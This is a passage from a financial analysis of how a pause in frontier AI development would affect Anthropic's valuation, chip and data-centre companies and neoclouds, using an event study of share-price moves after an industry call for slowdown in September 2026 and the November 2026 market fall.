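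Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as using AI models to build their successors, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic is willing to pace its development only if the rest of the industry does. This may be because a general pause would prevent rivals from building successors too.

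Recent sales suggest that a lead matters too. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz thinks one reason is that customers disliked several of its new Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions Fable's data-retention rules and a possible summer lull, so customers' opinions of the models may not explain all of the slowdown.

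A pause could nevertheless raise Anthropic's profit at first. Without research, the company could drop its short-term computing contracts. At the third-quarter rate, this would save $20 billion a year and raise its adjusted operating profit from roughly $10 billion to roughly $30 billion. It could save less on its long-term contracts, because it must pay for about 70 percent of their value whether or not it uses the capacity.

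The saving would last only as long as Anthropic could keep its prices up. If developers behind the frontier were free to catch up, several companies would soon sell models about as good as Claude, and customers would choose the cheapest. If use stayed the same, a price cut of 29 percent would cost Anthropic $20 billion a year and cancel the saving. A cut of 44 percent would leave it with no adjusted operating profit. Lower prices would attract more use, but serving it would also take more computing power. Rolfes says in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that the company can withstand falling prices if use grows faster than prices fall.

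These figures give a rough estimate of what Anthropic would be worth without further research. After tax at 21 percent, $30 billion of operating profit leaves about $24 billion. At 25 times profit, the business would be worth $600 billion. Adding roughly $240 billion in cash, including the proceeds of the share sale, brings the total to $840 billion. The remaining $660 billion of the offer price, or 44 percent, depends on profits growing by more than 5 percent a year. If profits did not grow, the total would be about $500 billion, a third of the offer price.

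Wider use of existing models could also supply some of that missing value. If it doubled the $24 billion, the company would be worth about $1.4 trillion, close to the offer price. But the company would have to avoid cutting its prices much, and once competitors have caught up, that is harder than getting more people to use its models.

The other groups depend less directly on better models. If AI developers stopped buying chips and nobody replaced them, Nvidia would lose about a quarter of next year's expected sales. Hyperscalers earn much of their profit from shopping, advertising and ordinary cloud services. They could also cut their capital spending, which was on track to reach about $700 billion in 2026. A 30 percent cut would save them about $210 billion a year in cash.

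### Debt and the life of a chip

A company that spends $10 billion on chips subtracts the cost from its profits gradually, over the years it expects to use them. This is called depreciation. Over five years the cost is $2 billion a year, and over three years it is $3.3 billion. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development.

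A pause could lengthen or shorten the time that chips stay in use. If models stopped growing, old chips could run them for more years. But a pause could also lower rents by putting idle research chips on the market, and an owner keeps a chip running only while it earns more than it costs to run. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and costs 60 cents an hour to run. The table shows how long it remains worth running.

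| | Useful life (years) |
|---|---|
| Rent falls 30% a year | 4.5 |
| Rent falls 20% a year, because chips go out of date more slowly | 7.2 |
| Rent halves at once, then falls 20% a year | 4.1 |

In the last case the chip lasts almost as long as it would without a pause but earns much less, so its owner would probably have to write down its value. Limits on making new chips would have the opposite effect, since existing chips would become scarce and rents would rise.

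Neoclouds are the most exposed to lower rents because they borrow so much. Suppose one buys $10 billion of chips with $8 billion of debt at 9 percent interest. It earns $4 billion a year in rent, and its annual costs are $0.8 billion to run the chips, $2 billion in depreciation and $0.72 billion in interest. That leaves a profit of $0.48 billion, which a 12 percent fall in rent would eliminate. A hyperscaler that bought the same chips with its own money would still break even if rent fell 30 percent.

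CoreWeave had little margin for such a fall even while demand was booming. In the third quarter of 2025, it made an operating profit of $52 million and owed $311 million in interest. Long contracts protect it as long as its customers can pay, but a pause would change the finances of the AI developers among them. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina 2026) reports that Gartner expects more than 80 percent of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030, a forecast that assumes no pause. If lenders feared a pause, neoclouds could have trouble replacing old loans even before the rents they charge fell.

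## How share prices moved on news of slower progress

If news makes a pause look more likely, investors are likely to sell shares in companies they think depend on better models. The best test so far came on Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower progress. Chip shares fell sharply that day and cybersecurity shares soared, while the American market as a whole hardly moved.

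### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a share's move came from one piece of news. The researcher first looks at earlier months to see how the share usually moves with the market. If it usually moves by *β* percent when the market moves by 1 percent, then on the day of the news

abnormal return = *R* − *β* × *M*

where *R* is the change in the share price and *M* is the change in the market, both in percent. Suppose chip shares usually move one and a half times as much as the market. On 14 September the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48 percent, so chip shares should have fallen about 0.72 percent. They fell 5.86 percent, which leaves an abnormal return of about −5.1 percent.

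The researcher then compares this figure with the share's ordinary daily moves, because a 5 percent fall means little for a share that often moves that much. The last step is to check whether other news could explain the move. Researchers usually study only a day or two of trading, because a longer period includes more unrelated news. But a short period misses trades by investors who guessed the news beforehand or took several days to work out what it meant.

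When the news is about AI, subtracting the overall market's move from a company's share price move also removes part of the news's effect, because AI companies make up so much of the market. On 14 September, Nvidia pulled the S&P 500 down more than any other company did.

### The first trading day after the call

Asian markets opened first. In Seoul, SK Hynix closed more than 6 percent lower and Samsung more than 4 percent lower, according to *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026). *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff* (Moadel, 2026) reported that shortly before the New York exchanges opened, a fund of memory companies was down 7 percent and a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was down 2 percent.

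The day turned out better for technology as a whole than these early figures suggested. Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) reports that the broader Nasdaq Composite was down 1.3 percent at one point but closed only 0.6 percent lower. Chip shares did not recover in the same way. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the usual measure of US-listed chip shares, closed down 5.86 percent, according to iNews24's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits New York Stocks* (2026, in Korean). The table shows only closing moves. Several come from a list of the day's biggest movers in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks surge Monday as chip names take a beating* (2026), so they are more extreme than the typical move in their group.

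| Group | Closing moves on 14 September 2026 (%) |
|---|---|
| Chips | Philadelphia index −5.9, Nvidia −3.4, Arm −9.3 |
| Memory | SK Hynix more than −6, Samsung more than −4 |
| Data-centre equipment | Coherent −12.5, Astera Labs −11.7, Hewlett Packard Enterprise −10.5 |
| Cybersecurity | Zscaler +16.8, CrowdStrike +13.9, Okta +12.0 |
| Other software | Autodesk +7.8, Intuit +5.5, Adobe +5.3 |
| Wider market | S&P 500 −0.5, Nasdaq Composite −0.6, Dow Jones −0.3 |

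A leading software fund beat a leading chip fund by 10.7 percentage points, the largest one-day gap on record. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI expected companies to keep buying security and monitoring software even if models improved more slowly. Amodei had just warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet, which must have helped companies that sell protection against attacks.

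The biggest buyers of chips did better than the sellers. In the morning, Alphabet (Google's parent company) rose almost 2 percent, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent, while Amazon fell 1.6 percent, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains, because communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes both, closed 2.8 percent higher, according to *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (Xinhua, 2026).

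Other news could also have moved share prices. Oil came close to $110 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds briefly touched 5 percent, and traders saw an 88 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates that Wednesday. Higher rates reduce the value of distant profits, so they could explain part of the fall in the shares of fast-growing chip companies. But they should have hurt software shares too, and those rose. The call for a slowdown explains much better why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

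Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company with a large stake in OpenAI, fell 10.7 percent, but the causes are harder to separate. That weekend Sam Altman had both backed the slowdown and said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027. The delay meant SoftBank would have to wait longer to turn its stake into cash, which was bad news for its shareholders whether or not frontier AI development slowed.

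### What analysts made of it

Madison Rezaei of the research firm Bernstein pointed out that nobody had yet called for less capital spending or an end to training. But she wrote that "many investors have started to question what happens if training slows," as Moadel reported.

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson, an investment firm, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell, much as Amazon's cash flow surged after it cut back on building warehouses at the end of the pandemic. Nvidia and neoclouds such as CoreWeave would lose the most. Luria's account is close to the view that adoption would hold up while data-centre construction shrank, and the day's share prices fit it well. He doubted that a slowdown was coming, because no company had agreed to stop training.

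Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought the spending was safe. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and Chinese companies would not slow down at all. That could also explain why Meta's shares rose. But if most investors had agreed with him, they would have had little reason to sell shares in chipmakers, because the developers catching up would need chips.

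The rise in software shares is harder to reconcile with the view that adoption does not depend on better models, because investors in that part of the market, at least, seem to have believed that it did. Shares in Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe had fallen earlier because investors feared that AI would undercut the companies' products. When investors bought the shares back on news of slower progress, they were presumably betting that AI would replace less of that software, or replace it later.

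### The recovery

The losses did not last long. By 24 September the S&P 500 was 0.6 percent above its level before the call and the Nasdaq Composite was 2.3 percent above, judging by the closing figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/24/2026* (2026). Chip shares must also have climbed a good way after mid-September, because even several days of heavy losses in mid-October took the Philadelphia index only to its lowest point in nearly a month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026).

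The recovery in chip shares does not necessarily support the view that hardware demand would survive a pause, because a pause had become less likely. Trump had rejected a slowdown on the same Monday, no hyperscaler had cut its spending, and by the end of the month the leading companies had signed an accord to press ahead. Investors could have bought the shares back for these reasons while still thinking that a pause would do chipmakers great harm.

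### Two earlier falls

Nvidia's shares had fallen much further on 27 January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap models alarmed investors. Nvidia lost almost 17 percent of its value that day, or nearly $600 billion (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*).

DeepSeek's models led investors to fear that AI would need fewer chips to reach any given level of ability, even as it kept improving. In September 2026 they worried instead that AI would improve more slowly, giving developers less reason to buy chips for the next model.

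Satya Nadella and Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, argued the same day, following Jevons, that people would use much more AI if it became cheaper. Kahn added that even cheap reasoning models could need a lot of chips. Nvidia's revenue shows that demand for chips did keep growing, and by the end of October 2025 the company was worth about 70 percent more than after the fall.

Investors who sold on 27 January were therefore wrong about chip demand, at least for the next two years. But what happened to Nvidia after January 2025 is weak evidence of what would happen in a pause, because frontier models kept improving. Developers could put the savings from DeepSeek's methods into larger training runs, and agents created new demand for inference. During a pause, developers could not use the savings to train more capable models, so growth in chip demand would have to come from serving existing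 models.

Shares in the memory makers Micron, SK Hynix and SanDisk had already dropped 30 percent by 28 July 2026, before Amodei's call, and were still falling, according to a headline that Moadel links to. Nvidia was greatly increasing its commitments to buy memory in the quarter that ended that month, so the fall in share prices did not mean that orders were falling. Because memory shares had recently lost 30 percent without any talk of a pause, a 6 percent loss in one day is weak evidence that memory makers depend on training more than other chip companies do.

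### The market fall of November 2026

On 5 November, two days after Democrats won control of Congress, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq Composite 5.5 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026). AI companies led the decline. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reported that in the early afternoon the Philadelphia index was down almost 10 percent and Micron about 15 percent. By then, American shares had lost roughly $3 trillion in value.

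CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) attributed the fall in share prices to concern that the new Congress could slow the construction of data centres. Trump also blamed the Democrats' victory. MacCarthy and Klaus called this a rewriting of history, arguing that AI shares had already fallen sharply in October, when investors realised that revenue was unlikely to match the scale of investment.

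The order of events helps to test the two explanations.

| Date | What happened | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 16 October | The Philadelphia index falls on eight trading days in a row, by 15.7% in all | Doubts about returns |
| 14 and 15 October | Gartner publishes its estimate of a shortfall in AI revenue, and investors sell CoreWeave's bonds and shares | Doubts about returns |
| 30 October | The Philadelphia index is down more than 7% by late morning | Doubts about returns |
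| 4 November | The market rises, but companies that supply power and cooling to data centres plunge | The election |
| 5 November | Chip shares and the whole market plunge | Either |

The eight-day slide was the longest for chip shares since 2008, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row* (Ehsan, 2026). It began a week before Gartner's estimate, so the estimate cannot have started it. Rising borrowing costs may have contributed more to the slide. *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the fall drew attention to the cost of financing AI, and the rate on ten-year government bonds had reached 5.15 percent by 19 October. At the end of the month, *US AI Chip Selloff* (Shin, 2026, in Korean) also attributed a fall in chip shares to the burden of AI investment and worries about the earnings of large technology companies.

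Trading on 4 November, the day after the election, suggests that investors in October were not yet expecting a Democratic landslide. Vistra, which sells electricity, fell 14 percent that day, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, fell 13 percent. Investors who had already allowed for a landslide would have had no reason to sell so much. These falls are also the best evidence that the election mattered, because the Dow Jones index was rising 3 percent at the time, and general doubts about AI would be unlikely to cause falls mainly in companies exposed to limits on building.

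Investors knew the election results on 4 November, yet Nvidia lost only about 3 percent that day and almost 9 percent the next, a delay that is harder to explain. Perhaps they needed a day to work out what new governors and dozens of local votes would mean for chip orders. In the meantime, Asian investors had also sold heavily overnight, and technology companies had reported weaker results, after which Qualcomm and Arm each fell about 11 percent on 5 November. SK Hynix lost 9.4 percent in Seoul while shares rose in Hong Kong, Australia and India, where AI companies matter less, according to the Associated Press's *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026).

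The two explanations are compatible. In a commentary quoted by Associated Press, Ipek Ozkardeskaya of the bank Swissquote called the Democratic victory a potential obstacle to "an investment story already facing questions" about spending, returns and financing. The timing of the fall in chip shares suggests that those questions hurt them more than the election result did. The Philadelphia index closed at 13,218 on 6 October and 11,137 on 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) puts it at 9,627 on 2 December, still 36 percent higher than at the start of the year. So 58 percent of the fall between 6 October and 2 December had happened by 16 October, more than two weeks before election day.

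Neither explanation has much to do with a frontier pause. Voters wanted fewer data centres, which would limit the computing power available for every use of AI, whereas a pause would free some computing power. Investors who doubted the returns on AI were worried about customers. So the November fall is evidence of how quickly investors can pull money out of the build-out when they lose confidence in it, which could also happen in a pause.

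### Anthropic and its suppliers

In late November Anthropic's shares briefly seemed to diverge from those of the firms that supply its computing power. On 19 November, their first day of trading, they closed well above the offer price while the S&P 500 fell 2 percent, its sixth loss in a row, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On 25 November Anthropic rose 1 percent while Nvidia lost 3.8 percent, Micron more than 4.5 percent, Amazon 3 percent and Oracle 5 percent, Deutscher reported.

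This could mean that investors had begun to value companies that sell AI above those that build the hardware for it, as they might in a pause. But two days of share prices are weak evidence, and companies often price a first share sale low enough to produce a first-day gain. Anthropic's shares then fell from their first-day close of $97.17 to below $80 by 24 November, a loss of more than 17 percent in three trading days, while the S&P 500 rose slightly.

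Nvidia's shares also moved on news about its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, one of them with an alleged Chinese spy, according to MacCarthy and Klaus. Deutscher dates the resignation to 17 November, but MacCarthy and Klaus had already written about it on 16 November. The shares fell from $173.73 to as low as $125, then jumped 30 percent on 23 November when Huang returned. Both moves were several times larger than Nvidia's fall on 14 September, though nobody had changed any plans for training. Anthropic announced only on 30 November that it was postponing its next pretraining run, so the divergence cannot have been a reaction to that either.

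### From a share price to the effect of a pause

On 14 September investors learned only that a slowdown had become somewhat more likely. The resulting fall in a share price should be roughly

fall = rise in the probability of a pause × loss of value if the pause happens

For chip shares, the left side was about 5.1 percent. In the last section's example, a fast-growing company would lose 14 percent of its value if a pause only delayed its growth, and 48 percent if the pause slowed its growth for a decade. If investors expected chipmakers to lose 14 percent, the probability they assigned to a pause must have risen by 36 percentage points over the weekend. If they expected a loss of 48 percent, a rise of 11 points would be enough. The share price alone cannot show which loss they expected.

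A rise of 36 points seems too large for a call that explicitly ruled out halting training, so investors probably feared something worse than a short delay. They may also have been considering new regulation or how other investors would react. The moves on 14 September are therefore better evidence of which companies investors thought depended on frontier growth than of how much those companies would lose. Investors put chipmakers and suppliers of data-centre equipment in that group and left out most of the hyperscalers. They could be wrong, as those who sold Nvidia in January 2025 were wrong about chip demand.
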